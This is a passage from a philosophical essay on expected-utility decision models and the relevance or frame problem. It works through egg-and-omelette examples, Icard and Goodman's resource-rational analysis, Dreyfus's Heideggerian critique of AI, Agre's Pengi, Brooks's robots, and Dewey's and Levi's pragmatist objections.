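Screening off can also represent how relevance changes with the situation. *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (Icard and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Mary, who wears cycling gloves either because she is going cycling or because she has lost her usual gloves. Whether she has lost her usual gloves has no bearing on whether she has her bicycle with her until someone sees her wearing the cycling gloves. The loss then becomes relevant because it is another explanation for what she is wearing. The same graph represents both cases, so the model needs no separate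 rule for when the lost gloves are relevant.

This is a real reply to Dreyfus for any situation the graph covers. A standard procedure can trace the arrows for any question and any set of observations, and the program doesn't have to choose among rules for applying it. However, the result depends on which arrows the graph omits. Twenty variables in a fixed causal order allow 190 possible arrows, and each one omitted is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. In a realistic graph, many variables also have some path to the egg. Screening off removes only variables that make no difference, but a cook also has to ignore many that make a small difference.

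### What a fact is worth

The value of information measures how much a fact matters to a choice. For a variable X that the agent could check before acting, it is

VOI(X) = Σ P(x) · max over a of EU(a | x) − max over a of EU(a)

The first term is what the agent can expect if it learns the value of X and then picks the best act. The second is what it can expect if it acts now.

In the original omelette problem, the egg has a 0.8 chance of being good, and the best act is to use the saucer, which has an expected utility of 8.6. Suppose the cook could first put the egg in water, with the same probabilities as before. The egg sinks with probability 0.875, in which case it is good with probability 0.9, and floats with probability 0.125, in which case it is good with probability 0.1. The cook should use the bowl if the egg sinks, for an expected utility of 9, and throw the egg away if it floats,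 for 7.8. The expected utility with the test is 0.875 × 9 + 0.125 × 7.8 = 8.85, a gain of 0.25, so the cook should test the egg if filling a glass with water reduces utility by less than that.

Suppose the cook could instead check the date on the box, and would then put the chance of a good egg at either 0.75 or 0.85, with equal probability. Using the saucer is the best choice in both cases, so checking the date has no value, even though the date is relevant to whether the egg is good. An agent that uses the value of information can therefore ignore more than one that relies on screening off.

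The formula can also be applied to memory if recall is treated as a way of checking X. But the variable must already be in the model, as with the shop on the corner. A cook who has not thought of Tuesday's power cut therefore cannot calculate the value of remembering it.

An agent cannot always value facts one at a time. A cook needs both the date an egg was laid and today's date to work out the egg's age, and either date may be worthless alone. An agent that checked each fact separately would then ignore both. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations to value, and each calculation requires finding the best act for every possible answer.

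### Choosing a smaller model

Icard and Goodman include the cost of thinking in the calculation. They suppose that an agent has a full causal model P, too large to use, and could answer a question with any of various smaller models P\* that leave out some variables. The best one minimises

KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the smaller model's answer is from the full model's. It is the sum, over possible answers x, of P(x) · log₂[P(x) ÷ P\*(x)], with both probabilities conditioned on the agent's observations. The second term measures the resources needed to use the smaller model, for instance as a fixed amount per variable. An agent should always drop a variable that its observations screen off, because this reduces the second term and leaves the divergence unchanged.

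In an example from Icard and Goodman, air pressure is high or low each day and tends to stay as it was. The agent sees only sun or clouds, which are an imperfect sign of the pressure. In principle every past day bears on today's pressure, so the full model is infinite. But the divergence from the full model falls quickly as the agent includes more days. With a penalty of 0.02 per included day, the best model includes only one to three days, depending on how persistent the pressure is. With a penalty above 0.148, it includes only one day at every level of persistence they tried.

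How much accuracy an observer loses by ignoring Mary's lost gloves depends on the probabilities in the model. In an extreme case, the full model gives a probability of 0.673 that she has her bicycle, and the model without the gloves gives 0.955, a divergence of about 0.59 bits. The average divergence over more than 7 million settings of the probabilities is only 0.06 bits.

The smaller model can even lead to better guesses. Suppose the observer answers "bicycle" or "no bicycle" at random, with the probabilities that the model gives. In the extreme case, the observer is right 56 per cent of the time with the full model and 66 per cent with the smaller one, because the smaller model's overconfidence makes the observer choose the more likely answer more often. An observer who always chose the more likely answer would do equally well with either model, since both give "bicycle" the higher probability.

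Icard and Goodman then compare their account with experiments by the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues. People who predict an effect from one of its causes tend to forget that other causes could also produce it, while people who reason backwards from an effect to a cause usually remember the alternatives. This pattern fits the account if people work with accurate probabilities, because forgetting the alternative then lowers expected utility by an average of 0.174 when predicting and 0.378 when diagnosing. But for people who guess at random in the way just described, the losses are 0.198 and 0.044, so the account implies the opposite pattern. The experiments therefore support the account only together with an assumption about how people use their models.

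Fernbach and Rehder also found that people neglect alternatives even when this leads to egregiously wrong predictions. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may decide how much to consider for a whole type of inference rather than case by case. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis objects more generally that such research considers too narrow a range of models of the mind.

The main limitation for the relevance problem, which Icard and Goodman acknowledge, is that they analyse the choice from a "god's eye" point of view. The agent does not have the full model's answer to compare with, just as Savage's cook has no grand-world calculation. Their formula defines which variables an agent ought to consider, but the agent cannot use it to find them.

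### The cost of deciding what to ignore

Calculating the value of information raises the same difficulty. Floating the egg is worth 0.25. Suppose the test takes effort worth 0.05, but working out whether to do it takes effort worth 0.3. A cook who does both ends up with 8.85 − 0.35 = 8.5, which is less than the 8.6 from using the saucer without deliberating. To avoid this loss, the cook would first have to work out whether the calculation was worthwhile, which also takes effort, so Dreyfus's regress recurs with calculations in place of rules.

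A common response is that people are not perfectly rational: they use rules of thumb, stop early and make mistakes, and a theory of the mind need not describe them as doing better. Fodor answered that this does not explain where people stop, or why they so often stop in a sensible place. Wheeler puts the problem as a dilemma. If an agent has to judge when a rule of thumb applies, it needs to recognise the situation, and the regress continues. If it uses the rule everywhere, we have no reason to expect what it ignores to be irrelevant.

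The second half of the dilemma leaves out learning. A cook who floats eggs out of habit gets 8.85 − 0.05 = 8.8 without calculating anything, and may have the habit because it saved many past omelettes. What the cook checks and ignores then reflects what used to matter in that kitchen, although the cook follows no rule about relevance. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, study human thinking in general as the best use of limited computing power, and learning is one way people could approach that standard without calculating it. Neural networks with an attention mechanism likewise learn how much weight to give each part of their input.

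Learned shortcuts stop the regress, since a cook acting from habit does not need a rule for when to apply it. But the cook still had to work out what was relevant when learning the habit, and the habit may fail in a new case that differs from the old ones in a relevant way. For example, floating an egg tests only its age. A fresh egg with salmonella sinks like any other fresh egg, and the habit would not prompt the cook to think of salmonella.

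An agent can use a second shortcut to notice when the first has failed. Icard and Goodman cite evidence that people tend to add a new cause to their picture of a situation when they meet an apparent contradiction. This saves effort because the agent need not look for missing variables until something goes wrong. It works well for a rotten egg, which smells as soon as the cook opens it into a saucer, but not for salmonella, which gives no sign until after everyone has eaten the omelette.

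## The objection from know-how: Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus and Searle

A cook who floats eggs out of habit responds to what usually matters without working out what matters. Several philosophers think that most human action is like this, and that weighing facts and values is a special case that depends on it. If they are right, a decision table leaves out something that good choices depend on, and adding columns cannot supply it. The idea comes mainly from Martin Heidegger, writing in Germany in the 1920s, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in France in the 1940s. Both were phenomenologists, philosophers who try to describe experience as people live it. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, uses their work to judge attempts to build intelligent machines.

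### Hammers and houses

Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. A carpenter at work usually attends to the job and does not notice the hammer as an object with a certain length and weight. The hammer makes sense only together with the nails, the boards and the house the carpenter is building. Heidegger calls this way of being **readiness-to-hand**. Wheeler illustrates the links with his own computer. He uses it in his office in order to write a paper, as a step towards an analysis of the frame problem, for the sake of being an academic. The computer also runs games, which links it to negotiations with his son about how long to spend on them, and through those to being a good parent. Heidegger thought that all such links form one network, and that nothing in it has significance on its own.

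If the head flies off the hammer, the carpenter notices the hammer as a broken tool, not yet as a mere object. Heidegger calls this un-readiness-to-hand, and he includes tools that are missing or in the way. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture sees a damaged tyre, not a lump of rubber with a measurable mass. Only someone who steps back further, as a physicist might, deals with properties unrelated to any task. Heidegger calls this presence-at-hand.

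Decision tables seem best suited to moments when routine activity is interrupted. A cook who finds that every saucer is dirty has to stop and compare options. On Heidegger's account, the cook can do this only because kitchens are already familiar. Nobody has established how much of life consists of such interruptions. Wheeler and Dreyfus both regard this as an empirical question, though they disagree about much else.

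Dreyfus once took "ready-to-hand" to be a name for tools. He later came to think that the term describes how things draw a person into acting, so a hammer lying in a drawer is not ready-to-hand. Someone absorbed in where they are going walks out of a room without experiencing the door as a door, or experiencing it at all.

### A better grip

Merleau-Ponty explained how the body manages this. He observed that each painting in a gallery has a best distance from which to see it. Visitors find it by moving back and forth until the picture looks right. They don't need to know the distance beforehand, only to sense whether the last step made the picture look better or worse. Dreyfus describes skilled action in general as this kind of pull towards a "maximal grip" on the situation. Often people feel no pull, and he compares this to a radio beacon that guides a pilot by sending a signal only when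 the plane strays off course.

Experience changes what people feel drawn to do. According to Merleau-Ponty, someone who has learned their way around a city does not have to consult a stored map, because what they have learned shows in how the streets look to them. When a situation suggests no clear response, or the response turns out badly, the person learns to make finer distinctions, which suggest finer responses. For example, a practised cook can see that an egg has a thin shell and needs a light tap, which a beginner would miss.

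A mathematician could use a utility function to describe how the gallery visitor moves to the best viewing distance. If that distance is 2 metres, the utility of standing at distance d can be written as −(d − 2)². Moving from 5 metres to 4 then raises utility from −9 to −4, and the visitor acts as if maximising it. But the mathematician has chosen distance as the variable and knows where the peak is, and the visitor doesn't need to do either. A function of the same form would describe a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature. On Merleau-Ponty's account, the visitor differs from the thermostat because practice changes which features of the picture stand out and what counts as a good view.

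### Cutting grass and cutting cake

The American philosopher John Searle reached a similar view from ordinary sentences. The word "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or runs a mower over the cake has not done what they were asked. Searle also imagines a farm that sells strips of turf, where "cut half an acre of grass" means slicing it up much as one would slice a cake. Spelling out the instruction does not solve the problem, because a listener can misapply the added words too. Searle concluded that words, beliefs and desires have definite meanings only against **the Background**, a set of abilities and habits that do not themselves represent anything.

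The labels in a decision table also depend on the Background. "Break it into the bowl" does not rule out dropping the egg from two metres. Savage's mathematics avoids this ambiguity because it defines an act as an assignment of consequences to states, so dropping the egg from that height and tapping it on the rim as usual are different acts. But whoever fills in the table has to know which act the label stands for.

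Dreyfus nevertheless thinks Searle makes a mistake that goes back to Descartes. Searle holds that people assign functions to things that are, in themselves, only physical. In Dreyfus's view, this still splits the world into meaningless facts and the values that minds add to them. Heidegger denied that experience comes in two such layers. He wrote that people first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that hearing a pure noise takes an artificial frame of mind.

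### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a fact or rule and then applying it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people can do something intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. A chess player may recall a sound maxim at the wrong moment.
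3. To consider the proposition intelligently, they would therefore first have to consider another one about how to do that.
4. The same applies to the second proposition, so nobody could ever begin.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain things are true. His argument has the same structure as Dreyfus's regress of frames, but it applies to using any fact, not only to finding the relevant one.

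The argument counts against expected utility as a procedure if the procedure is supposed to make every choice intelligent, because multiplying, adding and judging when they are worth doing are themselves skills. It does not count against a person who calculates occasionally and otherwise relies on skill.

### The objection to expected utility

These ideas combine into an objection to expected-utility models:

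1. The models describe a situation by listing facts, which make up the states, and attaching utilities to consequences.
2. To be familiar with a situation is to be ready to respond to what matters in it, which is a skill.
3. No list of facts amounts to a skill, and attaching values to the facts only lengthens the list.
4. People need this familiarity to choose well, and even to decide what to put in the table.
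5. Expected-utility models therefore leave out something that people need in order to choose well.

Dreyfus supports the third premise with Heidegger's remark that anyone who takes refuge in "value-characteristics" is "far from even catching a glimpse of being as readiness-to-hand". Calling a hammer useful for hammering adds one more fact about it, but the description still leaves out the nails, the reason for building anything and the skill of swinging the hammer.

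This is a fair complaint about values attached to things one at a time, but utilities attach to whole consequences, so a model can express the fact that things have their value only in combination. For example, it can give a hammer without nails a utility of 0, nails without a hammer 0, and the two together 10. The difficulty is again that there are too many combinations for anyone to have a utility for each. A modeller can shorten the list by assuming that the value of some things depends on each other and the value of others does not, but choosing those assumptions sensibly requires roughly the carpenter's knowledge.

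Perkins (2011), in *Practical Reason Unbound*, uses Heidegger to criticize rational choice theory, which social scientists use to explain people's actions as choices of the best available option. He argues that the theory assumes "stable decision spaces", in which the possibilities are fixed before anyone chooses. He thinks people instead act within horizons that their own actions can shift. He still expects the theory to work where decision makers face a fixed set of possibilities. This is close to Binmore's restriction of the theory to small worlds, although Perkins's argument for it is very different.

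An economist who holds the as-if reading claims only to describe a pattern in the cook's choices. Such an economist can accept all five lines of the argument, because a description of that pattern does not need to include the cook's know-how.

But to find probabilities and utilities that fit the pattern, the economist must ask the cook about many bets on eggs. A cook thinking about a bet is no longer absorbed in cooking, so the answers may reveal preferences that played no part in the skilled activity. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, notes that people hammer worse when they watch themselves do it, at least in the short run, though watching themselves may help learners in the long run. The economist could observe the cook without interrupting, but would then see only a few of the choices that Savage's theorem requires.

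### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

Some philosophers reject the third premise. In their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. They thought Ryle was wrong to assume that people must consider a fact before they can act on it. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. The person knows that this opens the door and uses that knowledge without putting it into words or thinking about it. If people can use knowledge this way, the regress never starts.

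Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. A spectator who points at a cyclist might learn the same fact about the cyclist's way of riding and still be unable to ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that the rider knows the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which the spectator lacks. Critics have objected that this only renames the ability.

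Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, Savage's model cannot represent what the rider knows. In his model, a fact is the set of states in which it is true. "Tapping it like that opens an egg" is true in the same states for a cook who can do it and for someone who has only watched, so the model cannot represent the difference between what they know. The model of Blume and colleagues allows two descriptions of one fact to be separate tests. It could record that there is a difference, but only by giving the two descriptions different labels.

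Stanley and Williamson also separate know-how from ability, since a pianist who loses both arms may still know how to play. So their theory may refute the third premise as a claim about knowledge, but the model still omits the practical ability that a decision table presupposes.

The philosopher John McDowell questioned Dreyfus's account of skill itself. In a 2007 exchange in the journal *Inquiry*, Dreyfus maintained that people absorbed in what they are doing act without concepts. He gave the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who fielded superbly until he began to think about the easy throw to first base and could no longer make it reliably. McDowell replied that Knoblauch's trouble came from thinking about the movements of his arm. This did not show, McDowell argued, that Knoblauch had thrown well without concepts, because he had then been acting on the idea of throwing to first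 base. McDowell held that concepts need not be general rules that a person applies while detached from the situation.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle this. Asking absorbed people what they are thinking interrupts them, and a reason they give afterwards may or may not have guided them at the time. The outcome also matters less to decision theory than one might expect, because McDowell's view could make skilled action rational without providing the list of states in advance. On his view, a cook who throws an egg away can have done so for a reason, such as the smell, and a theorist could add "smells off" to the table. But the cook's concept may be of *this* smell and available only to someone standing over the egg.

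### Describing things by their roles

In the 1980s, a few researchers tried to build Heidegger's ideas into programs. Most AI researchers then assumed that an intelligent agent makes a plan and then carries it out. Philip Agre, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to doubt this after keeping detailed notes on his daily life. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), Agre recalls noting that cutlery kept sliding towards the waste disposal unit as he washed up, and then noticing similar small nuisances everywhere. He also read Heidegger, but had little success at first because he treated every text as a specification for a machine.

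Agre's thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), describes everyday life as almost entirely routine. People improvise by continually redeciding what to do now, and a plan is only one resource they may use. This works because their world is mostly familiar and benign.

With some help from Agre, his fellow student David Chapman wrote a program called Pengi to illustrate these ideas. It plays a video game in which the player and its enemies kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) say that the program's play is complex and looks planned, although it needs no explicit model of the world. Chapman later defended the program against a critic of such systems in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, and maintained that acting does not require plans.

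Pengi relies on **deictic representation**, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* contrast this with a conventional program, which might record that block 213 is at coordinates 427 and 991 and is next to bee 23. A deictic program instead represents "the block I'm pushing" or "the bee on the other side of this block". If the game has 30 blocks and 5 bees, the conventional program has to check a rule about a block and a bee against 150 pairs, while the deictic program checks it only against the pair that currently fills the two roles.

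The notes also show how rules can produce a pattern of behaviour that none of them describes. One rule makes the agent run away when something is chasing it, and another makes it kick through any wall it runs into. Together they make the agent flee and kick repeatedly, although neither rule specifies repetition.

Pengi fits decision theory better than its origins suggest. Savage's "sixth egg" is already a role, filled by a different egg every morning. A Markov decision process can have "a bee is chasing me" as a state as easily as a set of coordinates. Pengi's designers, not the program, chose the description of the game that made the relevance problem much easier.

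Agre came to think that Pengi was not the clear alternative he had hoped for. The program has a view of the whole game from above, as if from an infinite distance. Because it has no body and no real location, anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it has constant difficulty selecting what to track. It does fairly well by focusing on the nearest objects. The game is also partly random and full of opponents, so it lacks the stable arrangements that people rely on at home.

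Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) developed formal tools for describing such arrangements. It extends the idea of an environment to include the conventions and regularities that agents maintain as they act, and shows how these reduce the computation an agent needs. For example, a cook who always washes the pan after use never has to consider whether it is clean. A model can represent both this background fact and the cook's habit that keeps it true.

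### Robots without maps

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that continually consulted their sensors instead of a stored description of their surroundings, which would go out of date when someone moved a chair. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks 1991) reported that his robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. A later history with the same title quotes his protest that he had always allowed partial models of the world, although the title suggests that he rejected representation altogether. He objected to explicit representations of goals and to the complete, object-by-object models that AI researchers usually built.

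Dreyfus regards Brooks's work as an important advance but thinks neither Brooks nor Agre solved the relevance problem. Brooks's robots respond to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do, and do not learn. In Pengi, a rule makes the program kick a block when the block is close. Everything that could matter is settled beforehand, so the program exercises no skill and its experience never changes what it responds to. Heidegger's carpenter, by contrast, responds flexibly to the situation as a whole and senses whether the response is making things better or worse.

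Dreyfus is scornful of the project that came next, in which Brooks and Dennett tried to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would speak, coordinate its hands and eyes, and look after itself. He says that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the team had been making progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and had too few graduate students. Dreyfus thinks the mistake was to assume that human intelligence lies on the same scale as an insect's, which his brother compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

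### Representations tied to action

Wheeler agrees with Dreyfus that people always find themselves in a situation that already means something to them. But he thinks scientists have no reason to abandon their usual approach until someone can say what sort of mechanism could work this way. His first example is the female cricket, which finds a mate by moving towards the side on which her eardrum vibrates more strongly. She follows only males of her own species, because the nerve cells between her ears and her legs respond only to a song with the right rhythm. The researcher Barbara Webb built a robot to model this. A sound with the wrong rhythm fails to move the robot in the right way, so no part of it has to identify the sound and then judge whether it is relevant.

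Wheeler's next example does use representations. A robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system detects only motion, so it is blind when the robot stands still. Each time the robot moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles, then picks the clear heading closest to the light. It never records an obstacle's shape or position in the room. Wheeler calls such maps **action-oriented representations**. They describe the world from the agent's position, in terms of what it can do, and make sense only within a particular activity.

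This weakens the third premise, because it shows that an agent can represent a fact in terms of what to do about it. If the fact is "something to steer away from on the left", the agent does not have to work out its relevance separately. Dreyfus objects that any system with representations must still find the relevant ones. Wheeler replies that this robot does not have to search for them, since its only maps are the ones it needs for its only job.

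Wheeler concedes that a collection of such mechanisms does not explain how people move between activities or cope with new ones. He looks for an explanation in networks of artificial neurons where simulated chemicals spread and change how whole groups of neurons behave, so that each part continually alters what the others do. Researchers have evolved these networks to control robots, but only for simple tasks like homing in on a target. Wheeler admits that the evidence is far from decisive.

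Salay accepts Dreyfus's argument against programs that assign meanings first and apply them to situations afterwards. Such a program might store the fact that red means stop, and then have to work out that the rule does not apply when a police officer is waving traffic through. But she denies that the argument rules out representation in general. For that, Dreyfus would need a separate argument that nothing can be both a representation and part of an agent's practical engagement with its surroundings, and she finds none. Even if all thinking grew out of skills that involve no representations, thinking could still involve them, just as dancing grows out of movement and follows music even though movement in general does not.

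This seems right, and it limits the objection's force against decision models. Dreyfus's arguments make it doubtful that a person's familiarity with a situation could come from stored facts, but they don't show that an agent with that familiarity has no use for probabilities or utilities.

### The rabbit and the carrot

Dreyfus preferred a model from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out food, the experience strengthens connections in the part of its brain that processes smell. The next time it meets a similar smell, activity across that whole region settles into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman found that learning a new smell changed the patterns for all the others, and he concluded that a pattern reflects what a smell means to the rabbit rather than its chemistry. Salay adds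 that Freeman found the pattern for a given smell lasts only a few days, even under constant conditions. She points out that this counts against a fixed internal symbol for each smell, but not against other kinds of representation.

Dreyfus hoped that something similar in people would explain how they recognise what is relevant. His hardest case is a bet on a horse race. People usually consider the horse's age and record, the jockey and the competition, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, and an experienced gambler can see that this matters. Dreyfus suggests that situations that were relevant in the past remain at the edge of a person's experience and can draw their attention. This is plausible for a gambler who has lost money on an allergic horse, but it is less clear how it would help one who has never come across such a horse.

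In a footnote, Dreyfus adds that Freeman's model needs a method known as temporal-difference learning to explain how the rabbit actually gets to the carrot. In this method, an agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward it can expect from each situation s, and adjusts it after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α [ R + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ]

R is the reward received on that step, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor from the Markov decision process, and α controls how fast the agent learns. Suppose the rabbit expects 8 as it approaches the carrot, then finds the carrot wedged under a fence, a situation it has learned to value at 3. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and no reward yet, its estimate for the approach falls to 8 + 0.1 × (3 − 8) = 7.5. The drop from 8 to 3 can also prompt the rabbit to try something else, such as dragging the carrot. Dreyfus stresses that the rabbit need not have a goal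 in mind.

But the rabbit does need an expected reward, the same kind of quantity as the values in a Markov decision process. Dreyfus therefore seems to have no objection to values as such, provided that the agent learns them through its own activity and does not attach them to neutral facts. The formula applies only once the rabbit's life has been divided into situations. Freeman's patterns are supposed to provide that division, as a modeller does by choosing the states.

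Dreyfus did not think that programming Freeman's model would be enough to produce human intelligence, because what matters to people depends on their needs, the size of their bodies, how they move, their culture and how they see themselves. He thought a program would need a detailed model of a body very like ours, with its desires, pleasures and pains, and that nobody had any chance of building one. For Dreyfus, writing all of this into a utility function would only produce another list of value-characteristics. His requirement may be too strong. Even if people learn what matters by having bodies, a machine might learn it another way, and his essay does not consider a machine that learns it from what people have said and written.

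## The objection from pragmatism: problems and goals formed during action

Dreyfus objected that decision models leave out skill. The American pragmatists, who explained thinking by its role in action, object to the order of steps in these models. An expected-utility model needs a problem and a set of values before anyone can calculate, but the pragmatist John Dewey thought that people usually work out both while they are acting. Okrent argues in *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux* that Heidegger was close to the pragmatists here, since both held that people deal with things for a purpose before they make judgements about them.

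### When habit fails

Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) starts with habit. People mostly act without deliberating, and they begin to deliberate when something blocks them and their habits and impulses conflict. For example, a cook reaches for the sixth egg as usual, notices an odd smell and stops.

The cook then tries out the competing acts in imagination, which Dewey calls a "dramatic rehearsal". Unlike a real act, an imagined one can always be taken back. The cook follows each act to a welcome or unwelcome result and reacts to it much as if it were real. Deliberation ends when the cook finds an act that none of the competing tendencies still resists. On this account, people start with too many preferences, which clash, rather than with indifference, and a choice is "the emergence of a unified preference out of competing preferences". Savage's theory begins with preferences that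 are already unified, so Dewey is describing part of what happens before the axioms apply, a stage that Binmore said nobody had modelled.

Dewey contrasted rehearsal with calculation, by which he meant the utilitarian practice of adding up future pleasures and pains. He objected in *Human Nature and Conduct* that nobody can predict these, because they depend on a person's later moods and circumstances. He thought people's estimates of them reveal present character better than they predict the future. He also asked why someone who counts other people's suffering against an act should not simply become callous and so no longer have to count it. Neither objection applies directly to expected utility, because Savage's utilities measure what an agent prefers, which need not be pleasure, and a considerate agent can give a low utility to becoming callous. Dewey's view still differs from expected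 utility theory on the purpose of deliberation, which he took to be getting a stalled activity moving again rather than finding the act with the highest expected utility.

Dewey (1938), in *Logic*, extended this account to inquiry in general, which he defined as the controlled transformation of an unsettled situation into a settled one. He uses "situation" in a somewhat technical sense, as Burke notes in *What is a Situation?*, to mean the whole setting in which someone acts, not a list of the objects in it. An unsettled situation is not yet a problem. A set of course notes, *Summary of previous chapters*, gives Dewey's example of a fire in a crowded hall. At first people only sense that something is wrong. Once they see the problem as how to get everyone out, certain fixed facts become relevant, such as where the exits are and how crowds behave. These facts suggest a possible solution, perhaps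 emptying the hall row by row, which raises new questions, such as whether the side door is locked. Someone who saw the problem as how to put out the fire would have looked for different facts.

A decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. Savage left the choice of a small world to judgment, and Dewey describes how that judgment might work. His account of goals is harder to accept because it implies that the utilities may not exist before the inquiry either.

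### Ends-in-view

Dewey calls a goal an **end-in-view**, a foreseen result that guides a person's current action and that the person may revise while acting. According to *Human Nature and Conduct*, people first shot without targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the simpler case of a newborn who cries from hunger with no end in view, finds that crying brings food, and later cries in order to be fed. Activity continues after a person reaches an end. A sailor who arrives in harbour, for example, moves on to another activity.

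Dewey also distinguished an end-in-view, or aim, from a wish. People had long imagined flying, but he thought flight became an aim only when they studied how birds, which are heavier than air, stay up. Since an aim includes some idea of how to achieve it, learning about the means can change the aim.

Suppose a family wants to build a house on a hill for the view. They rate it at 10, against 7 for a house with a garden in the village. A survey then finds rock under the hill, and the extra cost lowers the hill house to 8. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would still favour it. But to save money the architect suggests a smaller kitchen, and the family imagines a week of living with it. They realise that what they have been looking forward to is having friends round for supper, and that friends would rarely drive up the hill on a weeknight. They reject the smaller kitchen, but now rate the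 original hill house at 6 before the extra cost, or 4 after it, and the garden house at 9. They knew about the drive up the hill all along, and neither house has changed. The extra cost explains only 2 points of the hill house's fall from 10 to 4.

Dewey sometimes went further and treated means and ends as two ways of looking at the same thing. This seems wrong for some means. A family building a house, for example, values the scaffolding only for the house it helps to build. Dewey was more convincing when he warned that people who fix on a single end overlook the other effects of what they do. But this is an argument against single goals, not against utility functions, which rate whole consequences, including side effects, much as Dewey wanted. He even proposed something like an economist's test of preference when he said, in a remark McDonald quotes, that the care people take over the means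 shows how much they value an end.

### Sociologists and economists

The German sociologist Hans Joas built a general theory of action on these ideas. In *The Creativity of Action* (1996), he argues that social theory has relied on two models, in which people either pursue ends rationally or follow social norms, and that it needs a third, creative model that includes both. His main objection to the rational model is that it treats the situation as neutral ground, where the actor arrives with ends already chosen, looks for means and obstacles, and acts. Joas thinks that goals are often vague at first, that people make them definite as they discover what they can do, and that new means can give rise to new goals.

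Understanding Society's *A pragmatist action theory* (2011) illustrates this with a basketball player driving towards the basket, whose moves depend from moment to moment on the other players. Decision theory can handle this example, because one of Savage's complete plans could include a response to everything the defenders might do, and the player wants to score throughout. The post's other example, a public speaker, is harder. The speaker arrives with a few goals and ideas, and the speech takes shape in response to the audience. A speaker who came to explain a new tax might end up wanting to calm people down.

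Joas also objects that any theory built on rational action creates a leftover category of non-rational action and grades what people do by how far it falls short of rationality. He finds this in the sociologist Max Weber's four types of action. In the fully rational type, the actor weighs means, ends, values and consequences. In each of the other types, the actor leaves out one or more of these, down to traditional action, where the actor considers only means. Play and improvisation then look like poor calculation. Weik (2012), in *Introducing "The Creativity of Action" Into Institutionalist Theory*, lists two further themes in Joas's case against rational-actor models: the actor's body and the actor's dependence on other people.

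In *Pragmatism and the untenable dualism of means and ends*, Josh Whitford (2002) applies Dewey's argument to rational choice theory, the version of these ideas that economists and many political scientists use. He criticises the picture of a person who carries a portfolio of fairly stable beliefs and desires and draws on it as needed. Critics often propose adding altruism or social norms to the portfolio. Whitford thinks that this still separates means from ends, and so keeps rational choice theory as the standard from which other theories depart.

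In *Economic Action and Embeddedness*, the economic sociologist Jens Beckert draws on Joas to argue that a theory of economic action should not assume ends fixed in advance. Beckert (2017) argues that modern economies are so complex and produce so much that is new that firms do not know which means lead to which results, and so cannot tell which strategy is best. Under this uncertainty, they have to interpret their situation, and they form their intentions as they do so. Beckert (2009) presents pragmatism as a workable alternative to rational choice for explaining economic behaviour.

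Uncertainty about means doesn't by itself show that ends are unsettled. A firm may want only profit and still have no idea how to get it. Beckert's conclusion fits better with a firm's more specific goals, such as what to make. A company that sets out to produce a strong glue and gets a weak one might find a use for weak glue, and then try to make it weaker still. Even if the company wanted profit all along, knowing that would not help an economist predict what it tried to make.

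### Choosing while values conflict

Dewey thought that a choice unifies a person's preferences, at least temporarily. Isaac Levi, a pragmatist philosopher and decision theorist, denied that it has to. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argued that people often have to act before they have settled a conflict between their values, and that they can do so rationally without pretending that it is settled.

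Levi represents such a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. An option is admissible if it is best according to at least one function in the set. Suppose the family cares about the view and about company and has not decided how to weigh them, so every weighting is permissible. The architect has also drawn up a compromise, a house halfway up the hill:

| | View | Company |
|---|---|---|
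| Hill house | 10 | 2 |
| Garden house | 3 | 10 |
| Halfway house | 5 | 5 |

If w is the weight on the view, the hill house scores 2 + 8w, the garden house 10 − 7w and the halfway house 5. Whatever w is, either the hill house or the garden house scores above 6, so the halfway house is not admissible, although it ranks second for both view and company. The family can choose between the other two by a further standard, such as avoiding the lowest score. By that standard they would choose the garden house, whose lowest score is 3, over the hill house, whose lowest is 2. Choosing it does not commit them to thinking that company matters more.

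Suppose the hill plot is sold. The halfway house then becomes admissible, because it beats the garden house whenever w is above about 0.71. Its lowest score is 5, so the same further standard now selects it. The family would choose the garden house from all three, but the halfway house if the hill house were not available. This violates Savage's conditions, because no single ranking of the three houses could produce both choices. Levi would answer that the family does not yet have a single ranking, and that demanding one would only hide the conflict.

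Levi's method extends the theory to represent someone whose goals are still unsettled at the moment of choice, while keeping probabilities and utilities. But the family must already know that view and company are the values in conflict. The method does not explain how they would come to consider a third value, such as privacy.

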